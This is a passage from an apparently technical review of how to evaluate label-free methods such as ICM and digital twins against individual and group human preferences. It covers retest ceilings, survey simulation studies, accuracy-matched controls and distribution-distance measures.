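Suppose a rater's recorded choice differs from her settled preference with probability q. A method that always predicted her settled preference would match her recorded choices with probability 1 − q. This is higher than her retest agreement because a retest compares two recorded choices, either of which can differ from her settled preference.

| q | Retest agreement | Best possible accuracy | Best accuracy ÷ retest agreement |
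|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.21 |

Several studies divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement and call the result normalised accuracy. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a value of 1.0 means that the model matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. A method can score 1.0 and still fall short of the highest possible accuracy. When q is 0.1, for example, a method scores 1.0 with an accuracy of 82%, although 90% is possible.

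How much the division exaggerates depends on how a person's inconsistency is spread across questions. If Ann tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs and never changes her answer on the rest, retest agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 90%, so the division doesn't exaggerate. In general, if a person gives their most likely answer to a question with probability m, retest agreement on that question is at least m² and at most m, however many options there are. The best possible average accuracy is therefore between r and √r, where r is average retest agreement.

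This range assumes that the two answers are independent. If Ann remembers her first answers and repeats them, including any slips, retest agreement can be higher than the best possible accuracy. Dividing a method's accuracy by it then understates how well the method did.

Accuracy measured on fifty choices from one person is also imprecise. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so an observed 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 69% to 91%. If a method's true accuracy were exactly 80% for each of 1,000 people, its measured accuracy would still range from about 60% to about 96% by chance. A researcher who picked out the people with the highest measured accuracy would therefore be selecting mostly for luck.

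Averaging over many people makes the estimate of accuracy more precise. If true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over 100 people with 50 choices each has a standard error of about 1 point. Treating the 5,000 choices as independent would understate the standard error as 0.6 points.

### Interviews and two-week retests

In an early large study of this kind, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. They gave a language model one person's full transcript and asked it to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

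The model matched participants' answers 68.85% of the time, and participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. By the argument above, the best possible accuracy was between 81% and 90%, so the model achieved between 76% and 85% of it, and 0.85 is the most favourable estimate.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and left out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

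| What the prediction used | Match with the participant's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A few demographic facts, such as age, race and political leaning | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the participant's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always predicting the most common answer gives a normalised accuracy of 75% without any information about the person. Demographic facts raised this by only about one point, and the interview raised it by ten. The richest simulation closed two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and retest agreement. If the true ceiling is as high as 89%, it closed a little under half of the gap.

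For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran a simulation with no personal information. The simulation based on demographics matched this generic one on 75% of answers and the actual person on 61%. The simulation based on the interview and surveys matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%. This is good evidence that the model drew information about the individual from the interview and surveys.

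The result is less relevant to label-free methods because the model was given so much material. The interview contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. When the answer is in the transcript, the model is copying a label that the person supplied. The survey answers are also labels, but for neighbouring questions. Much less material would have worked nearly as well, though, since removing a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

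The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The personal material didn't improve the simulations' predictions of these choices, so a model that can reproduce what people say about themselves may still fail to predict what they do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever material they were given, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

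Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that is given one person's real responses so it can answer new questions as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for an average of 2.4 hours each in *Twin-2K-500*. They gave a model each person's answers to about 400 questions and had it predict the answers to 88 others, which the person had answered twice.

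For yes/no questions, Toubia and colleagues counted matches. For questions with a numerical scale, accuracy was 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. The twins scored 71.7% and the retest 81.7%, a ratio of about 88%. But random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the retest score, because a guess on a numerical scale is rarely wrong by the full length of the scale. The twins' score was 56% of the way from the guessing score to the retest score. Toubia and colleagues did not report a model's accuracy when given only demographic facts.

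Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions.

| What the model received about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
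| Answers to 14 demographic questions | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding nearly 500 answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. By this measure, a twin differs little from a typical member of its demographic group.

This is partly because answers near the middle of the scale score well on the accuracy measure. If people's ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 7, always answering 4 scores 0.71 and guessing at random scores 0.62. A method that ignores the individual can therefore do well. Correlation measures whether the twins give higher answers for people whose own answers were higher, and the full twins did better on it than the demographic twins. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on feeling a lack of control. Demographic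 twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both kinds of twin are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

Still, an average correlation of about 0.2 is weak. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best configuration reached only 0.232. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

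The revision by Park and colleagues probably reports better results because of its questions as well as its newer model. Its survey questions resemble the material in the prompt, which they describe as predicting like with like, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tested unfamiliar situations. Where the tasks are similar, the findings agree: rich personal material improved accuracy little in Peng and colleagues' new studies and not at all in Park and colleagues' economic games. Predicting a reader's taste in poems is closer to the survey task if the description covers what she reads and why, and closer to the new studies if it covers her job and her politics.

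Even a twin that beats these baselines may not be good enough to stand in for a person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) separately examines whether the personal information in twins is strong and stable enough for them to replace some human answers in a statistical estimate.

### Ratings of chatbot replies

Datasets that record who gave each rating are closer than survey answers to the labels that ICM produces for pairs of replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links people's ratings of chatbot replies to their demographic details and their statements of how a chatbot should behave. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries.

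A method could use those statements to label replies on behalf of each participant. But participants wrote their own prompts, so they mostly rated different replies, and a researcher can't compare one person's rating of a reply with the majority's or another participant's. The median participant also completed only six conversations, though each included several ratings.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset better suited to this purpose. Its median participant completed 26 conversations, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so both missing baselines are possible wherever people compared the same replies. The dataset also uses replies generated to differ from one another, because ordinary samples from a model tend to be alike, and choices between near-identical replies reveal little about how people's tastes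 differ.

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to test how much a person's own ratings add to everyone else's. They trained one model on the pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant. Both were among the four chatbots in the PRISM-X experiment described earlier, which took place two years after the original study. Participants, who didn't know which chatbot was which, chose the opening reply from the model with individual numbers in 31.8% of trials, from the pooled model in 28.5%, from an ordinary model in 22.0%, and from a model whose prompt described them in 17.7%.

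After full conversations, participants rated the individually trained model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of what could be learned from the ratings was therefore common to many people, at least with so few conversations from each. The model that used written descriptions did poorly, which is discouraging for any method that relies on them, but much of the poor result reflects the model's shorter replies. The experiment also tested how well models write for a person, which is harder than choosing between two finished replies.

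None of these studies is strictly label-free. The individually trained model learned from the person's own ratings, the twins received hundreds of the person's answers, and the interviews contained some answers outright. The runs with only demographic facts come closest, but they barely improved on always guessing the most common answer in one study and on having no information at all in the other.

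### Whether a rating is the preference

Checking a model's labels against a person's recorded choices treats those choices as the person's actual preferences. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. It measured people's preferences in several ways in the same session, and the measures often disagreed. Ratings and the price people said they would pay identified the same favourite chatbot 72.3% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which chatbot a person spoke to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time, where chance is 25%. A method could therefore be accurate on one measure of a person's preferences and poor on another.

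Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse what goes wrong when people have to choose one of two options. They model a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible decision rules, and no fixed way to trade them off. Their running example is a runaway trolley that will hit one of two groups. If one group is a thousand people and the other includes the respondent's mother, saving the most people conflicts with saving family, and the respondent may have no answer they would stand behind. If the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority favours either, and the respondent is indifferent.

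A forced choice records both situations as an ordinary preference. The usual statistical models, such as Bradley–Terry, treat any hesitation as noise around a single underlying score. Bradley–Terry turns the difference between two options' scores into a probability of choosing each.

Forced choices can also fail to capture a priority at all. Suppose Ann is choosing poems for an anthology and wants variety. Whether she prefers the sad poem in a pair depends on how many sad poems are in the rest of the book, and she can't express that by choosing between two poems. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind can't be detected from pairwise comparisons.

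These problems also affect the retest ceiling. If Ann resolves conflicts by tossing a coin, her retest agreement falls, and the researcher can see that something is uncertain. But if she always picks the shorter poem, her answers are consistent, and a method that learned to prefer shorter poems would score perfectly on those pairs without capturing anything she cares about.

One remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. Suppose Ann would do so on 10 of the 50 pairs. If she has to choose anyway, her answers on those ten are random, and a method that matched her real preferences perfectly would average 45 out of 50. If she can report indecision, the researcher can score the other 40 pairs separately and check whether the method is less confident about the ten. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when it could use such reports. When the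 simulated people instead resolved indecision in ways that didn't match the learner's assumptions, its losses were large on some measures and modest on others. The simulations show that honest reports of indecision are useful, but not how often real people would give them.

A person may also revise a choice after thinking about it. Kirk and colleagues showed participants statements that the participants had written two years earlier about how a chatbot should behave. 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, but 46.8% edited it, mostly in small ways. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, so their agreement is weaker evidence of stability than a second statement written from scratch would be. The statements also describe general wishes, which may be more stable than a choice between two particular replies.

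In retest data, a slip, a change of mind after rereading and a real change of taste all look the same. A researcher can learn more by asking Ann again about the pairs where her choice and the method's label differ. If q is 0.1, a perfect method's labels differ from her choices only where she departed from her settled preference, so she would switch to the method's answer about 90% of the time. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, she would switch on only 18% of these pairs.

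Ann shouldn't see the labels, and the researcher should mix in pairs where the label and her choice agree so that she can't infer from the selection that she made a mistake. A perfect method would differ from her on only about five of 50 pairs, so the researcher would have to pool the results of many readers. The researcher also has to decide beforehand whether the target is Ann's first reaction or her considered judgement, because a method could match one better than the other.

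### ICM and single individuals

The ICM experiments by Wen, Shrivastava, Mahbub and their colleagues do not score labels against a single person's ratings. On Alpaca and the surveys, the target was a majority answer. Mahbub and colleagues used personas, but even the most fine-grained ones represent types of user rather than individuals, and the paper suggests individual-level personas as future work.

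Computing time is one obstacle. Mahbub and colleagues ran a separate search for each persona and each division of the data, and report that one search took four to six hours. If searches for individuals took as long, running one for each of 100 people would take 400 to 600 hours of computing.

A more basic concern is that real people may be less coherent than the labels ICM looks for. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between participants' answers to two different survey questions was 0.12. It was 0.36 in simulations based on demographic facts and 0.21 in simulations based on interviews and surveys. The simulations also tied attitudes too closely to political ideology. The average correlation was 0.57 in the simulations based on demographic facts and 0.38 in those based on interviews and surveys, compared with 0.26 among the participants.

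In those simulations, the model answered from a prompt, without ICM. But ICM rewards labels that the model can predict from one another, so given only a short description of Ann, it may well produce the labels of the most typical person who fits that description. Her unusual opinions would lower the score of a correct labelling. Coherence might still help with individuals, as it did with groups, if the model's first guesses contain many random errors that the search can remove. It would take an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

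The Twin-2K-500 data would allow a first test. Each participant decided whether to buy 40 products at stated prices, and did so again at least a week later. A researcher could give ICM the participant's 14 demographic answers, have it label the 40 decisions, score the labels against the first set of decisions, and use the second set to estimate the ceiling. Prices varied at random between participants, so the majority baseline would have to take price into account. Comparing ICM's labels with zero-shot labels from the same model, given the same descriptions, would show whether the search had moved the labels towards the person's own decisions or towards the stereotype.

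## Comparison with group opinions and the spread of human disagreement

Researchers who cannot score labels against one person's choices can score them against the answer most members of a group gave. Surveys already contain many such answers, and a group's majority answer is more stable than any single member's. But the majority answer doesn't show how large the majority was, so a label can count as fully correct on a question that split the group almost in half.

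### Moral judgements with a majority answer

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on moral judgements with four base models. One dataset they used, Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Its creators present it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a moral standard. On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels matched the recorded judgements at least 81% of the time with every model. ICM did better than prompting the chat versions of the models, even with labelled examples, and about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

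The ETHICS benchmark sorts its items by type of moral reasoning. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements and from about 58% to 80% on items about duty and fairness, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian items. The larger Llama model's accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on the utilitarian items, which were the hardest for all four models.

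Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. One of their example items suggests another explanation, which is that reasonable people could answer differently. The question is whether an afternoon of hide and seek was more pleasant when it made a younger brother giggle or when it tired him out enough for a nap, and answering it takes little moral calculation.

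ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, using rules such as requiring four of five raters to agree, so it leaves out most contested cases. If opinion on an item splits 90 to 10, at least four of five randomly chosen raters agree 92% of the time. If it splits 55 to 45, they agree only 39% of the time, and in about a third of those cases the agreeing raters hold the minority view. A high score on ETHICS is therefore mainly evidence about questions that most people answer alike, and the gold labels on the few close items that remain are unreliable.

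A third dataset combines articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, and measures how consistently a model affirms each group's rights. ICM failed on 4.1% of the statements, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for the chat models. But affirming the right appears to be the correct answer every time, so a search that labelled every statement true would make no errors. Such uniform labels also score highly on mutual predictability. The low failure rate would be better evidence of moral judgement if the dataset also contained statements that a good labeller should reject.

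### Labels on behalf of countries, parties and types of user

Mahbub and colleagues tested whether ICM could recover the views of particular groups. In their main experiment, the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled claims about a persona, such as that most people from Brazil would say women should have equal rights with men. The researchers then put these labelled claims in a prompt for the chat version of the model, which answered new questions on behalf of the same persona. They compared the results with those from a prompt that gave the same claims gold labels.

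| Dataset | Personas | What the score measures | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | Match with the country's most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans, independents | Match with the group's most common survey answer | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four types of chatbot user | Choice of the reply that the type prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
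| OvertonBench | Three US political groups | A judge model's rating of written answers, up to 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Without any examples, the chat model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA, so both kinds of label helped considerably. The OvertonBench scores depend on how well the judge model recognises a group's views, though its ratings have a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings.

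ICM's labels worked almost as well as gold labels when used as examples, even though many of them were wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. It was about 90% for both Democrats and Republicans, but 76% for independents. In Persona-Tailoring, where guessing gives 50%, it was 86% for users who want an empathetic coach and only 58% for users who want scholarly nuance.

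More accurate labels did not always help more. For the scholarly type, examples whose labels were 58% correct raised accuracy on new questions from 66% to 70%. On OvertonBench, the labels for Republicans were the least accurate, at 62.5%, yet the Republican score rose the most, from 2.80 to 3.88. The labels for independents were 98% accurate, and the score for independents rose from 3.82 to 4.18. The Republican score had more room to rise, but the questions and candidate answers in the prompt may also help the model whether or not their labels are right.

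The gains were also uneven across groups. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. It rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents. Independents disagree with one another on many issues, so their most common answer may lead by only a small margin, which gives a model little basis for predicting it.

Model size also mattered. Only the 70-billion-parameter model fully matched gold labels on GlobalOpinionQA. On three of the four datasets, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did worse with ICM's examples than with none.

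Part of the measured error may come from the wording of the claims. They are about what "the majority" of a group would answer, but the gold label is based on the most common answer, and GlobalOpinionQA includes questions with three options. If 40% of a country choose the first option, 35% the second and 25% the third, no option has a majority. A model that correctly labels all three claims false is then marked wrong on the first.

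### Four human labels for Nigeria

Mahbub and colleagues also tried adding four human labels for each of the three countries where ICM did worst, one in each of four divisions of the data. In each division, they ran an ordinary search, replaced the label that the other labels predicted least well with the survey's answer, and ran the search again with that answer fixed.

For Nigeria, label accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, and accuracy on new questions reached 70%. The size of the second gain is unclear. The paper describes a jump of more than thirty points from a baseline of roughly 50%, which would put the result above 80% rather than at 70%. If the reported 33% increase is relative, accuracy started at about 53% and rose by about 17 points.

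The choice of questions to label seemed to matter a great deal. Accuracy for Nigeria was 42% with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen questions, and 37% with labels on the questions where the chat model was least confident. Correct labels should not normally push accuracy below 50%, so these low figures suggest that single searches vary widely. All of these experiments used one fixed random seed, so the better method's advantage may be partly luck.

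Coherence fell as accuracy rose. Some fall was to be expected, because holding some labels fixed leaves the search fewer labellings to choose from and so cannot raise the best available score. But a user without gold labels who chose between Nigeria's two label sets by coherence would have kept the less accurate one.

Coherence was a better guide when every label set contained the same number of human labels. For each of the three countries, the method with the most coherent labels also had the highest accuracy on new questions, though its labels were not always the most accurate. For Indonesia, random selection gave labels that were 81% accurate and led to 54% accuracy on new questions, while the more coherent set was 75% accurate and led to 61%.

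### What the accuracy-matched controls isolate

Wen and colleagues ran their accuracy-matched control to rule out that the models are simply robust to wrong labels on these benchmarks. They suspect that ICM's labels did better than equally accurate ones because ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

Mahbub and colleagues matched the accuracy to within half a percentage point for each persona and averaged the results of five random alterations. The altered labels did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the small OLMo model on OpinionQA, where every method was close to chance. The direction of the effect is well supported, although the 24 combinations are not independent tests because they share data and models.

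The size of the advantage of ICM's labels is less certain. It is roughly eight points on both survey datasets according to the paper's text, but smaller in the detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA, which come from dividing the data into four parts and testing on each in turn.

| Examples in the prompt | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM's labels | 68.8% | 73.0% | 65.8% | 79.1% | 71.7% |
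| Accuracy-matched labels | 64.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| Gold labels | 68.5% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 76.8% | 70.9% |
| No examples | 60.3% | 64.8% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |

The advantage over the control averages 4.7 points and ranges from zero to 8.5 points across the four parts. With so few parts, the standard error of the average is about 1.8 points. The figure of eight points may come from a different comparison, since ICM's advantage over a prompt with no examples is 7.8 points. The paper also claims that accurate but incoherent labels give the model essentially no usable information, but in these results they keep about 40% of ICM's gain over a prompt with no examples.

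The control also changes which claims are mislabeled, not just how coherent the labels are. Suppose ICM labels 100 claims and gets 80 right. To alter the labels without changing their accuracy, a researcher might correct ten of the mistakes and introduce ten new ones among the claims that ICM had right. ICM's own mistakes tend to be on claims where the model has little or incorrect information about the group, while the new mistakes can fall on obvious claims. An example stating that most Brazilians oppose equal rights for women probably misleads a model more than a wrong answer to a question on which its predictions were uncertain.

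The advantage of ICM's labels may therefore come from the kind of mistakes they contain. If a model would already answer a question about Nigeria wrongly, a label that repeats the mistake does little further harm. This would explain why gold labels did no better as examples than ICM's labels, which were about 81% accurate on average across the 13 countries. Correcting the model's mistakes on one set of questions apparently did little to improve its answers to the next set.

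This explanation overlaps with coherence, since the model can also predict mistakes that it would make itself. A different control could separate the two. The researcher would again make 20 of the 100 labels wrong, but by a rule that the model can learn and that contradicts the answers it already gives, such as reversing the answer to every question about religion. The researcher would then check that the full set scores as high on mutual predictability as ICM's labels. If the set worked as well as ICM's labels on questions about other subjects, coherence would be the likely cause. If it did as badly as randomly altered labels, the cause would probably be agreement with the answers the model already gives.

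### Distance from a spread of answers

Scoring against the majority treats a group that splits 55 to 45 like one that splits 95 to 5. To take account of the difference, a researcher can compare a predicted label distribution with the observed one. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose answer k, and qₖ is the predicted share. The distance is 0 if the prediction is perfect and 1 if it gives no weight to any answer that people chose. It is half the Manhattan distance, which is the summed gap calculated earlier for the two poems.

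Matching a group's majority answer and predicting its split of answers are different standards, and they can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Suppose 55% of a group answer yes. A method that predicts 100% yes matches the majority, but its total variation distance from the group's answers is 0.45. A method that predicts 48% yes gets the majority wrong, yet its distance is only 0.07.

Total variation ignores the order of answers on a rating scale. Wasserstein distance accounts for it by measuring how far, on average, answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a dataset in which four people rated the sarcasm of a reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Predictions that everyone says 4 or that everyone says 6 both have a total variation distance of 1 from these ratings, but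 their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25. For yes/no answers scored as 0 and 1, the two measures are identical.

LeWiDi is a series of competitions in predicting disagreement. The 2025 edition used four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, the answer of each annotator, or both. Scoring the two separately helps because a method can get the distribution right while assigning the answers to the wrong people.

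One paraphrase item shows the limits of a single label. The four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and they answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. Any single rating is at least 3.25 points from their answers on average, and ratings from −1 to 4 achieve that minimum.

With so few annotators, even a perfect prediction of the population's opinion misses the recorded answers. If 60% of people would say yes, a sample of five can contain 40%, 60% or 80% who say yes, but a prediction of 60% matches only one of those results. The average distance is:

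| Prediction for an item on which 60% would say yes | Five people asked | 100 people asked | Everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% yes | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 50% yes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With five people per item, a perfect prediction scores only slightly better than predicting an even split for every item. A researcher could still tell the two apart by averaging over a few hundred items, but should not expect any method to score below 0.17 on items like this one. The irony dataset in LeWiDi typically has about five annotators per item, so a score well above zero there does not necessarily mean a method is poor. National surveys usually ask enough people for this problem to be small.

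The observed spread can also contain mistakes. The sentence dataset in LeWiDi comes from a project that asked annotators to explain their labels, then to judge whether each label and explanation was valid. The competition used only the labels from the first round, before these judgments, so a method that matched its distributions exactly would reproduce any errors along with the real differences of interpretation. Similarly, part of the spread in any survey comes from people who would answer differently if asked again.

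Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, use a third measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Kullback-Leibler divergence penalises confident predictions more heavily than total variation distance does. For an item that splits 55 to 45, changing a prediction from 99% yes to 99.9% yes raises the total variation distance only from 0.44 to 0.449, but raises the divergence from about 1.4 to 2.4. At 100% yes, the divergence is infinite. A researcher who uses it to score bare True/False labels therefore gets an infinite penalty on every item with any disagreement, so total variation is more practical for ICM.

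### Getting a distribution from yes/no labels

Mahbub and colleagues say they compare predicted and observed opinion distributions for each persona, but the figure they cite shows accuracy, and the paper reports no distance between distributions. It does report calibration error, which is low when answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. ICM's examples lowered this error from 0.195 to 0.155 on GlobalOpinionQA, close to the 0.158 from gold labels.

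A model's confidence that an answer is the most common one should not be read as the share of people who give that answer. A model with strong evidence that 55% of Brazilians would say yes should assign a probability close to 100% to the claim that the majority would say yes. Pavlovic and colleagues consider calibration error unsuitable for items on which people disagree, because it uses only the most likely answer and not the rest of the distribution.

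Repeating the search and counting the labels does not measure how much people disagree. If six of ten ICM runs label a claim true, the search is unstable on that claim, and it would be a coincidence if 60% of people agreed with the claim.

A more promising approach is to put the share into the claim. For each survey question, the researcher could write nine claims, stating that more than 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of Nigerians would answer yes. The consistency rule would require that if more than 70% would answer yes, more than 60% would too. Only ten of the 512 ways to label the nine claims satisfy this rule. If the labels are right, the point where they change from true to false places the share within a range of ten percentage points, so the middle of the range is off by at most five points.

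Mahbub, Wen and their colleagues have not tried this with ICM. It would involve nine times as many claims and about 81 times as much computation, because computation grows with the square of the number of items. Labels that put every share between 50% and 60% would also be easy to predict from one another, so the researcher would have to check that the method did better than giving every question the same distribution.

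Another approach is to label for several groups and add up the results, weighted by group size. This can distort the total even when every label is correct, because one majority label per group treats each group as unanimous. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, and 60% of A, 40% of B and 60% of C would say yes. The majority labels are yes, no and yes, which implies that 70% of the population would say yes. The true share is 54%.

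Using smaller groups reduces this problem, and the smallest possible group is one simulated person. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, had base models write life stories in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". He matched the stories to the demographic make-up of the target population and had the model answer survey questions as the person in each story. The distribution of answers matched Pew surveys more closely than answers produced with earlier kinds of persona description, including for under-represented groups. This method does not use an ICM search. Adding one for every story would raise the same problems of computation and stereotyping as running ICM for individual readers.

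Two of the LeWiDi teams also built distributions from predictions for individuals, in their case the actual annotators. They benefited from having examples of each annotator's earlier answers, which a label-free method doesn't have.

### Predicting people without matching their disagreement

A model can predict individual choices fairly well and still poorly reflect how much people disagree. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave about 2,900 American adults pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and other respects, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4 and told it either to choose directly or to reason first. The percentages below convert their correlations into rates of agreement, assuming each story is equally likely to be chosen.

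| Whose choices they compare | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, choosing directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 choosing directly, asked twice | 0.83 | 92% |

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This doesn't require knowing anything about the individual, because the most popular choice is also a better predictor than another person's choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the story most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs when it chose directly and 92% when it reasoned first, with standard errors of about 12 points. A model that always picked the majority's story would have had a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with individual choices, so GPT-5.4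 was close to the limit for that strategy.

By the same estimate, about 20% of people on average truly preferred the less popular story, after allowing for inconsistent answers. Two of GPT-5.4's answers to the same pair agreed about 92% of the time, compared with 61% for two people, so estimating disagreement from the model's repeated answers would make Americans look far more united than they are. Abdel Haq, Chandra and their co-authors do not claim that the model's answers mimic the human distribution.

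Adding a respondent's age, sex and family situation to the prompt did not meaningfully improve the results, nor did adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and similar subjects. Most of the survey studies also found that demographic facts had a weak effect on predictions for individuals.

The study supports using a model to estimate average preferences. When GPT-5.4 chose without reasoning first, the income values its choices implied for the 28 basic life stories rose one for one with those implied by people's choices. The researchers questioned the model before the results were public, so it could not have learned them from the paper. Reasoning first made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but worse at matching their trade-off between income and length of life, so scoring only the choices would have favored the version with less accurate trade-offs.

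GPT-5.4 had also learned from human feedback, so the study does not show what a base model could do with its own labels.

### When people accept more than one answer

A distribution of forced choices can also misrepresent what people think. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings for which several answers may be reasonable. It compares forced choices with response sets, in which a rater selects every answer that seems reasonable.

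Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Forty accept only "yes", 20 accept only "no", and 40 find both answers reasonable. If these last 40 all say yes when forced to choose, 80% of the survey answers are yes. If they all say no, 40% are yes. Everyone holds the same opinion in both cases, but the majority answer changes, and the total variation distance between the two sets of survey results is 0.4.

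With response sets, 80 people accept "yes" and 60 accept "no". Most people would therefore find either answer from a label-free method reasonable, and a researcher could score the answer by the share of people who accept it. The forced choices alone don't contain this information. To recover it, the researcher needs to know how often people who said yes would also have accepted no, which Guerdan and colleagues include as a separate quantity in their model of the ratings. For simplicity, they assume that everyone who accepts both answers to an item chooses between them in the same way, which may not hold for contested political or moral questions.

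One study had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The model that agreed best with human ratings by the usual measure performed 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for multiple reasonable answers. The usual method can favour a model that chooses between acceptable answers as the raters do over one that better recognises which answers are acceptable.

The same risk applies to comparisons between ICM and gold labels on Alpaca or OpinionQA. If raters and ICM could both use the label "either", the comparison would show how many of ICM's apparent errors are on items where both answers are acceptable. ICM could then also avoid the confident labels that other unsupervised methods give to normative claims.

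### Whether survey-based results are stable

All these comparisons assume that the model would give similar answers if the researcher asked slightly differently. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested this assumption for surveys that measure how closely a language model matches a culture's views. They examined whether the results are stable when the test design changes, whether a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They found significant limitations in this approach and recommended systematic robustness checks.

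In the life-story study, people were slightly influenced by which story they saw first. The order affected GPT-5.4 about five times as strongly, and in the opposite direction, when it chose directly. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as strong as in people and in the same direction. Random ordering keeps this from biasing the average results, but the order can still decide an individual label.

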